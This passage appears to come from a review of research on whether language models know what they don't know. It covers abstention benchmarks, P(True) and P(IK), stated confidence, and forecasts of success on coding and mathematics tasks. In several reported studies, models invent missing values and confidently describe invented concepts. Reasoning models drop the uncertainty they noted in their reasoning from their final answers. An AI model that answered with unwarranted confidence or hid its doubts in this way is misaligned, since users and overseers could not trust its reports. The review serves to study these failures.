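| Imagination | 15% | What the fastest form of transport will be in 2050 |
| Too many variables | 10% | How long 24 dollars will last somebody who spends "3 or 5" dollars a week |

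The last example is arguably answerable (eight weeks, or nearly five), which shows how much depends on what the analysts accepted as an answer.

The dataset, SelfAware, also includes 2,337 answerable questions from three existing collections. Yin and colleagues chose the questions whose wording was closest to that of the unanswerable ones. They used a text-similarity model to compare each reply with a set of sentences that express uncertainty, and counted the reply as uncertain if any part of it scored above 0.75 against any of these sentences. They then computed an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of uncertain replies that went to unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that got an uncertain reply).

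Among the 20 models tested, larger models scored higher, as did models trained to follow instructions. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored highest, at 75.47%, compared with 84.93% for two human volunteers. Both figures are rough because GPT-4 and the volunteers each judged only 100 questions.

SelfAware shows that models can often recognise a question with no definite answer. It is weak evidence of self-knowledge in the sense used here, because Yin and colleagues assumed that models know the answers to the answerable questions, since those answers are in Wikipedia. GPT-4 got only 42.64% of them right. The score therefore penalises a model for admitting ignorance of anything that is in Wikipedia. A model with GPT-4's accuracy and perfect self-knowledge would decline all 1,032 unanswerable questions and the roughly 1,340 answerable ones it would get wrong. Its recall would be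 100%, its precision 43% and its F1 score 61%, well below what GPT-4 achieved.

Amayuelas and colleagues built a dataset called Known-Unknown Questions. Crowd workers wrote 3,437 unanswerable questions and explained why each has no answer, and the researchers matched them with 3,447 answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into six categories: the future, unsolved problems, controversial matters, false assumptions, counterfactuals and ambiguity. For example, "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which watermelon.

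Before fine-tuning on the dataset, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 had an equal error rate of 0.451, meaning that at the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, it missed 45% of unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged 45% of answerable ones. Fine-tuning cut this to 0.252, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.251. The model also improved on SelfAware, where its error rate fell from 0.419 to 0.232. In separate trials with smaller training sets, a few hundred examples were enough for models to begin improving.

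The labels on those training examples would have been the same for any model, whatever it knew, so Llama 2 must have learned to recognise unanswerable questions and say so. The fine-tuned models also became slightly less accurate on the answerable questions. Other work suggests that recognising unanswerable questions has little to do with how much a model knows. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model with only 3 billion parameters, trained to abstain, declined SelfAware's unanswerable questions more reliably than the much larger models it was compared with.

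### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

By 2025 there were many such datasets, each covering one or two ways a question can go wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 of them, with more than 35,000 questions, and tested 20 models. It distinguishes six scenarios: the answer is unknown to everyone, the premise is false, the question is subjective, the context lacks a key detail, the user's intention is unclear, or the model's information may be out of date. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without the dog's weight.

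Their definition of abstention includes saying "I don't know", pointing out the missing detail and giving only a partial answer. A small language model judged whether each reply abstained, and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on medical questions with missing context. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family made almost no difference, contrary to the trend Yin and colleagues had found among older models.

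Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the reasoning models were otherwise better. The researchers tested this by taking standard problems and deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem. They often mentioned uncertainty in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

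Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training is the cause. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a correct final answer, so if every training problem has one, a model never gains anything by saying that a problem can't be solved. Checkpoints from the Tülu 3 project, which released a model from each stage of training, fit this explanation. Abstention improved in most scenarios through the earlier stages, then fell after the stage that used this kind of reward.

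Later work supports the finding with other models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on questions from AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with one value removed. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The models usually detected the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway. A reward that discouraged reasoning past that point raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

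All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 participants whose answers Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because they first chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to bring up the problem in a free reply.

These results are mostly about how models handle questions, and they don't show that reasoning training damages self-knowledge. In five of AbstentionBench's six scenarios, the right response is the same for every model. Models also seem to fail partly because they don't act on problems they have already detected. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. In some settings, detection may be simple. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński,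 Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a conversation had supplied enough information for an answer, and the probes did no better than a classifier based only on which words appeared.

### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

Testing a model on obscure facts is laborious because somebody has to find the facts and grade the answers. Invented concepts are easier to use, since any description of one is a hallucination. Jung and Gonen (2026) produced 62,411 of them for *PhantomBench* by recombining parts of real names, such as turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only names that never occurred in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models either whether a concept exists or a question that assumes it does, such as what it means or when it originated.

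Across six widely used open models, hallucination rates were 16.2% when the models were asked whether a concept exists and 33.4% when they were asked what it means. The gap was wider for some newer models. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted 6.3% of invented terms when asked whether they exist, but explained the meaning of 41.6% when asked what they mean. So a model can have enough information to reject a term and still describe it when the wording of the question implies that it exists.

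Jung and Gonen then asked whether models' behaviour on invented concepts predicts their behaviour on real but rare ones, which occur at most 15 times in the corpus. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four types of question and two sets of concepts. Abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those on rare concepts, but 0.306 with those on common concepts, which occur at least 500 times. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept exists and declined to give only the particular detail, for instance because a chemical process has no location.

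This makes invented concepts useful for estimating how often a model will decline to discuss obscure material. But the correlation is between average rates, so it can't show whether a model declines the rare concepts it doesn't know. A model that knew half of them and declined only the other half would have the same abstention rate as one that declined half at random. Some of the models that did best on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1-8B, also abstained more often on common ones, so part of their success may be due to general caution.

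An abstention can contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that had counted as abstentions and found false or invented claims about related matters in 17% of them.

### EHQ-3000 and answers that are out of reach

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) object that nobody can answer SelfAware's questions. Their test, EHQ-3000, is meant to contain questions that have definite answers unavailable to the model. It has 750 questions about each of the following: invented people, places and works; events after the model's training data ends; obscure but true facts; and documents from which the researchers removed the requested value.

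The description doesn't fit all four types. Nobody can say where an invented institute is, so questions about one are unanswerable in the ordinary sense. Questions about obscure facts do have answers. The researchers chose them because they expected models not to know the answers, but they didn't test each model first. Across the 14 models in the main analysis, 23.6% of replies to these questions were correct and unhedged.

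The overall score combines three parts:

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30\,E_1 + 0.45\,E_2 + 0.25\,E_3$$

$E_1$ is the share of replies that abstain or hedge, $E_2$ is the share that avoid an unhedged false answer, and $E_3$ is one minus the expected calibration error on the unhedged answers. The 14 models, all running without reasoning, had weighted scores between 0.31 and 0.81. Şenol and colleagues chose the weights themselves. A model that hedged on everything would score 1 on both $E_1$ and $E_2$.

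The missing values were put back into 259 of the documents to check whether models were abstaining out of general caution. Models abstained in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing, answered correctly in 99.2% when it was present, and did both in 95.8%. This is strong evidence that they were responding to the document. The other three types of question had no matching control, such as real institutes to compare with the invented ones, so a high abstention rate there might reflect either good judgement or reluctance to answer.

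Models that scored well on invented entities also tended to score well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Scores on the incomplete documents had almost no correlation with any of these (between −0.21 and 0.02). Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked first on the documents and tenth on invented entities. This would be expected if the two meanings of "unknown" involved separate abilities, one for noticing a gap in a text and another for noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. But with 14 models the estimates are imprecise, and a general reluctance to answer could also produce the high correlations among the other three types.

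The rankings should be treated with some caution too. Human coders checked a sample of 560 replies and found that the automatic scoring had understated abstention and hedging by about 14 percentage points on average, and that its errors differed between model families.

### Can a model tell a flawed question from its own ignorance?

A model's reason for declining to answer matters in practice because the remedies differ. The model should ask the user if the question leaves something out, and search if it lacks a fact it needs. Ren and colleagues built UA-Bench to test whether models can tell which applies. A model must answer the question, output "Data Uncertain" if the question has no unique answer, or output "Model Uncertain" if it has a unique answer that the model can't supply.

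The benchmark has more than 3,500 questions. The unanswerable factual questions come from SelfAware. The answerable ones come from two collections that normally require a web search or supporting documents, which the models did not get. In the mathematical part, the answerable questions are olympiad problems and the unanswerable ones are problems with missing conditions. An answerable question counts as "model uncertain" only after the model being tested fails to answer it correctly, which includes declining to answer.

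Let $N$ be the number of unanswerable questions and $M$ the number of answerable ones that the model fails. Suppose it correctly says "Data Uncertain" on $TP$ of the former and wrongly says it on $FP$ of the latter. Precision and recall for data uncertainty are

$$P = \frac{TP/N}{TP/N + FP/M}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{N}$$

and F1 is their harmonic mean. The score for model uncertainty swaps the roles of the two sets. Some of the results on factual questions, for models without a thinking mode switched on, appear below with two artificial baselines calculated from these formulas. All figures are percentages.

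| | Accuracy | Data uncertainty F1 | Model uncertainty F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| Always "Data Uncertain" | 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Coin toss between the two labels | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models handle data uncertainty reasonably well and model uncertainty poorly. The first conclusion looks generous, because a program that always replied "Data Uncertain" would score 66.7%, only three points below Qwen3-8B. On factual questions, eight of the 18 models tested had a lower average score than a coin toss would.

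When models did abstain, they often gave the wrong reason. Some called the question about the dragon page vague or unverifiable, although it is clear. One model replied to the question about deaf people's thoughts that it lacked access to the relevant studies, although no study could settle the question.

Thinking before answering had mixed effects. On the mathematical questions, the thinking version of the largest Qwen3 model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but its F1 for model uncertainty was 0.0, against 84.8 for the ordinary version. Ren and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat every problem as solvable, and so attribute their failures to the question. Yet GPT-5 mini, also a thinking model, had the best score on the same measure (89.5), and thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score on factual questions from 55.2 to 65.0.

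Even a high score here would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. If a model declines an answerable question that it could have got right, the scoring counts the question as a failure and "Model Uncertain" as the correct label. Declining lowers only the separate accuracy figure. A model could therefore score 100% on both F1 measures by declining everything and labelling each question by its type. And since no model answered more than a third of the factual questions correctly, a question looking hard would be a good enough reason to choose "Model Uncertain".

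### Recent events, changed answers and names that look real

Some questions change class over time. Amayuelas and colleagues include "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" in their dataset as unanswerable, which it is today. In ten years it will have an answer, but a model trained before then will not know it.

An event after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, is unknown to that model, even though anybody who reads the news can know about it. To recognise a question about such an event, the model needs to know its own cutoff and roughly when the event happened. Knowing the cutoff is a coarse kind of self-knowledge, since one date covers thousands of questions. Even researchers cannot always get the date, and Şenol and colleagues had to use an upper bound for DeepSeek V4 because its developer had not published the cutoff. They found that 4.8% of replies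 about events after the cutoff were correct and unhedged, though some of those may be lucky guesses or reasonable extrapolations from earlier events.

Changed answers are harder to detect. Suppose a country has replaced its prime minister since a model's training ended, and the model names the previous one ten times out of ten. The question counts as known under an old answer key and unknown under a current one, though the model hasn't changed. Its confidence was justified when the data was collected. AbstentionBench treats a question as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the most recent cutoff among the models. On these questions, models with higher overall accuracy tended to abstain less. A good reply would give the name with the date of the information. For that, a model has to know that prime ministers change and that its own information has an end date, and inspecting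 its memory of the name would reveal neither.

Invented names that resemble real ones cause a different problem. Jung and Gonen asked about the location of the "Delta Air train crash", a name their program had assembled from parts of real ones. Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Qwen3-8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, but then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 by a train derailment near Atlanta. The researchers marked this as a hallucination. Other replies substituted a real term without saying so. For example, one reply to a question about "deathinducing excitation" explained the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. That might be the answer a user wanted if they had mistyped the term, but the model should tell them about the substitution.

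Absence from a corpus also doesn't prove that a name is invented. Jung and Gonen ran a web search on a subset of their concepts, which flagged 4.6% as existing after all, although removing these did not change their findings. To a model, a rare name it never learned may look much like an invented one. It can correctly reply "I don't recognise that name" in both cases, but "that doesn't exist" is correct only for the invented name.

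## Predicting success before and after answering

A model can estimate its chances on a question before it answers or afterwards. As *CALIBER* points out, the two estimates rest on different information:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is any reasoning the model has written, $\hat{y}$ is its answer, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia says Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40% of the time. Before it answers, the ideal estimate of the probability that it will be correct is 60%. Afterwards, the ideal estimate is 100% if it said Canberra and 0% if it said Sydney. The first estimate is the average of the second over all the answers the model might give. The first can identify the question as uncertain for this model, but deciding whether to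 trust a particular reply requires the second.

### Asking about the answer and asking about the model

Researchers use three main measures. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, estimated before it answers. Stated confidence is a percentage or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is.

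Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True) and P(IK) in 2022, observe that P(True) is a question about the world. Whether Sydney is the capital of Australia doesn't depend on who says so, and a model could judge that answer without any information about itself. P(IK) and "How sure are you?" are questions about the model, because the right answer to each differs from one model to another.

The wording of a request for stated confidence can blur this distinction. If a prompt shows an answer and asks for the probability that it is correct, the model can judge that answer, much as with P(True). Asking before the model answers avoids this, provided the model doesn't work out the answer first. The prompt in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) therefore includes the instruction "Do not solve it at all, simply reflect on your confidence".

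### P(True) and the effect of seeing other answers

Kadavath and colleagues tested language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them without any training as assistants. They sampled a model's answer to a question, then gave the same model a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". The prompt did not identify the proposed answer as the model's own.

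The large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but answering these only requires comparing the options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, so the models were better at picking the best option than at recognising that none was right.

Models had even more trouble judging their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help models tell right answers from wrong ones. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones, which makes sense because a capable model's mistakes tend to be plausible.

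The models judged short answers significantly better when the prompt included five of their own sampled answers, but they gained less on computer programs and on full solutions to mathematics problems. In one worked example, the prompt contains the question of who was the third president of the United States, five "brainstormed ideas" (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington), and Monroe as the answer to be judged. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

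Part of this gain may come from output consistency, which a single answer cannot reveal. A list in which Jefferson appears twice and Monroe once could lower P(True) for Monroe even if the model has no other information about the presidents. If so, the improved P(True) has the same weakness as other measures of consistency, since a list that repeats Sydney five times would make Sydney look more credible.

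In chat models, P(True) depends on who gave the answer. It shouldn't, because it is meant to be the probability that the answer is true. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) showed six open models each option of a multiple-choice question, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

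Putting the answer in the user's message also improved calibration, and the researchers recommend this as an easy remedy. However, the change may not make the confidence more informative. Three of every four options were wrong and the models were overconfident overall, so lowering every confidence by the same amount would also have improved the scores.

The same experiments suggest that much of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. When calibration was measured on the probabilities of the answer options, this training raised expected calibration error by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added about 3 more. Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar miscalibration in an early assistant trained on human preferences, but largely corrected it by raising the temperature to 2.5. This suggests that the model's probabilities had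 become too extreme but kept much of their information.

### Training a model to estimate P(IK)

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues first measured what each model could answer. They sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and graded them. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and ten labelled "I don't know". For a prediction $p$, the average loss on that question is

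$$L(p) = -\tfrac{20}{30} \ln p - \tfrac{10}{30} \ln (1 - p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 2/3$. So the model learns to predict a success rate, and uncertain questions get targets between 0 and 1.

The prediction comes from a value head, an extra output that produces a single number from the model's internal state at the end of the question. The researchers trained the head and the rest of the model together. They also tried training the model to write its chances of success as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains.

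They trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model only on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They trained another on TriviaQA and three other kinds of task, but not on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model answers correctly more than half the time from the rest.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of task |
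|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (completing a story passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. What the model learned carried over only partly and unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, it gave low scores to nearly all the LAMBADA questions, and its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on a broader set of tasks improved the predictions even on GSM8K, which was in neither training set.

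P(IK) also changed when the prompt included extra information. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt also included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the model had been trained to estimate P(IK) only on bare questions. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones. On mathematics problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct solution. Misleading hints partly fooled the model. Hints taken from unrelated problems lowered P(IK).

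These results show that P(IK) reflects more than a memory of which questions were hard in training. They're weaker evidence that the model examines its own knowledge, because anybody who saw the article about Idaho could predict that the rodeo question had become easy. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the head might be learning how hard questions are in general, and their comparison of two models found only a small signal specific to each model.

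### What happens to the estimate when the model learns new facts

Larger models have some of this ability without special training. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models, yes or no, whether they could answer a factual question correctly. They scored each reply as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In the Qwen2.5 family, the AUROC was 0.519 for the model with half a billion parameters and 0.819 for the one with 32 billion.

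They then fine-tuned seven models on new facts. Accuracy rose by 2 to 12 percentage points in all seven, but in six of them the yes-or-no judgement became less accurate. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved from 39% to 51% correct, while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Some models declined questions they could now answer, and others answered yes to questions they still got wrong. Further training on the yes-or-no question raised the AUROC above its starting value in every model and kept most of the gain in knowledge.

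If a model made this judgement by checking whether it could retrieve an answer, the judgement should have changed as the model learned the new facts. It didn't, which suggests the model relies on learned associations that have to be updated separately. But training on plain answers may also have disrupted how the models respond to yes-or-no prompts, in which case the lower score would be weak evidence about self-knowledge.

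### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns when researchers train it to predict its own accuracy. They used ten open models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. One set was medical, and the other four were a general science collection and a set of arithmetic problems, each in a four-option and a ten-option version. The multiple-choice format let them measure accuracy on each question directly, as the probability the model gave to the correct option.

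The researchers first asked each model for its percentage chance of being right. These estimates had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then trained small additions to each model, together with a linear probe on its final hidden state, to predict accuracy. On held-out topics, the correlation rose to 0.73.

The two figures come from different formats, a written percentage and a probe, so training may not explain all of the improvement. Small models may have information that their percentages don't reflect. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Stated confidence that varies so little can't correlate strongly with correctness. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that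 small models' stated confidence on the same science collection averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities.

A correlation of 0.73 looks like a success, but Yax and colleagues found that the trained confidence often followed output consistency instead of accuracy. They define consistency from the entropy $H$ of the probabilities over the $M$ options:

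$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

It is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it treats all options alike. Suppose three models have to choose the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth:

| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
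| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two models are equally consistent. If trained confidence follows consistency, both will predict that they are likely to succeed, although the second will be wrong nearly every time.

The plots for Qwen3.5-9B show this pattern clearly. On held-out medical topics, the plot of trained confidence against accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence is high where the model reliably picks the correct option, falls in the middle, and rises again where the model gives the correct option almost no probability because it consistently picks a wrong one. The predicted accuracy never falls below chance (25%), although the true accuracy does on many questions. The same confidence values lie close to a straight line when plotted against consistency. Their correlation is 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

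The result was the opposite on the arithmetic problems, where the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues suspected that this was because the test questions were similar to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic problems were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training data included additions of one-digit numbers and multiplications by two-digit ones. The held-out science and medical questions, by contrast, came from whole subjects absent from the training data, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

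To test this explanation, the researchers ran every trained model on all five sets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every set, including arithmetic. The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning from the nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the trained confidence tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

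Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to what an outside observer could do. Someone who watched a model do thousands of sums would learn which kinds it gets wrong, without access to its internal state. Tracking consistency is closer to self-knowledge in the ordinary sense, because it depends on how settled the model is on an answer. It also appears earlier in training and carries over to new subjects. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy, so the probe was not just reading consistency off the final output.

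A predictor that tracks how consistent a model's answers are is still useful when the model is rarely consistently wrong, which is why its correlation with accuracy can reach 0.81 on the medical questions. But it fails badly on the model's confident errors, which users most need to be warned about.

The study covers fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so larger models may behave differently. The training also turned each model into a predictor that can no longer answer questions, so users would have to run the original model alongside it.

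### Stated confidence in frontier models

The percentages that frontier models state are more informative than those of small models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer with a probability. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known texts (such as the fifth word of a Harry Potter chapter) and facts the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

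Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. Somebody who guessed at random and always gave themselves a 25% chance of being right would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. Within a family, larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did slightly worse at high effort, scoring 0.121.

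One human volunteer, who could search the internet for up to a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models (lower is better). But Brier scores also tend to improve when more answers are right. Somebody who is right with frequency $a$ and always states that frequency as their confidence scores $a(1-a)$. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7%, and its actual score was 28% lower. The volunteer got 70.5% right, which gives 0.208, and actually scored 50% lower than that. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence was more informative about individual answers than Gemini's. Searching may explain some of the difference, since people can usually tell whether they have found what they were looking for.

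A model that is well calibrated on one task may be badly calibrated on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested question answering from documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on most of its answers and was right on about 82% of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test when the evidence was easy to find. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell real faces from AI-generated ones. On that task, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

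It's also unclear whether stated confidence mainly measures the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for ratings on a verbal scale and 0.20 for numerical ratings, but 0.02 for confidence computed from token probabilities. Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80) than stated confidence did (0.51 to 0.68).

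This result might only show that the models withhold an answer whenever their confidence falls below some level. Confidence would then predict the decision well even if it were a poor estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder was nearly useless for predicting correctness but still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer. In these models, stated confidence seems to express a readiness to commit to an answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true.

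### Predicting success on longer tasks

An estimate made after answering can use the answer as well as everything available beforehand, so an ideal forecaster would never do worse by waiting. Waiting usually seems to help on single questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained estimators for Qwen3-8B, and the AUROC rose from 0.785 before the response to 0.884 after it in one domain, and from 0.650 to 0.725 in another. The two estimators were also trained differently, so the response may not explain the whole gain. The earlier estimate takes only 25 to 44 milliseconds, whereas the later one has to wait for the response, which took tens to hundreds of seconds in these tests.

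On tasks with many steps, models often fail to use the extra information. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with 1,140 short programming tasks and asked models to estimate their chance of solving each one before attempting it. They switched reasoning off because a model could otherwise solve the task in its reasoning and then report on the result. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable models weren't generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

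In a second experiment, the researchers offered models contracts that paid a dollar for solving a task and cost a dollar for failing. With a probability of success $p$, the expected profit from accepting is

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

so a contract is worth accepting only if $p$ is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that puts its chances at 80% on every task expects to earn 60 cents per contract, accepts them all and on average earns nothing.

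Each model received nine contracts in a row and could see the outcomes of earlier ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of them. It could already rank the tasks better than chance, and its AUROC didn't improve. Its estimates of success fell only a little, but it earned more because it required a higher estimate before accepting a contract. All the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence.

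The third experiment followed ten models through 499 tasks that involved fixing problems in real software. After every step, the model estimated its chances of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. For only four of the ten models, the estimate after submitting a solution separated successes from failures significantly better than the first estimate did. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

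*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 100 harder software tasks. It extends P(IK) to the probability that a model will succeed at a task. A second copy of the model estimated this probability, either from the task description and existing code or after seeing the finished solution.

| | Actual success rate | Average estimate after seeing the solution | AUROC before | AUROC after |
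|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

For all three models, estimates made before answering separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but there is no sign that seeing the solution helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case, a model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it had identified a technical detail that would be hard to get right. After seeing a tidy solution, it estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

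Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidence fell more on failed solutions than on successful ones, although this difference was not significant either. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell about equally on both, so the estimates were more realistic on average but were no better for telling failed solutions from successful ones.

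Forecasts also far exceeded results in a test on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because the conjecture had already been solved or its statement was defective. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

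Its forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714, though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use such forecasts to decide which problems to give the model first, but the forecasts would be badly misleading about how many it would solve.

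## What a model's internal states reveal about its knowledge

A model's hidden states can contain information about its knowledge that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Researchers have found internal signals that separate questions a model can answer from those it can't, but they disagree about what these signals indicate. A signal might show that the model recognises a name, that it is recalling something it has learned about that name, or that its answer is true.

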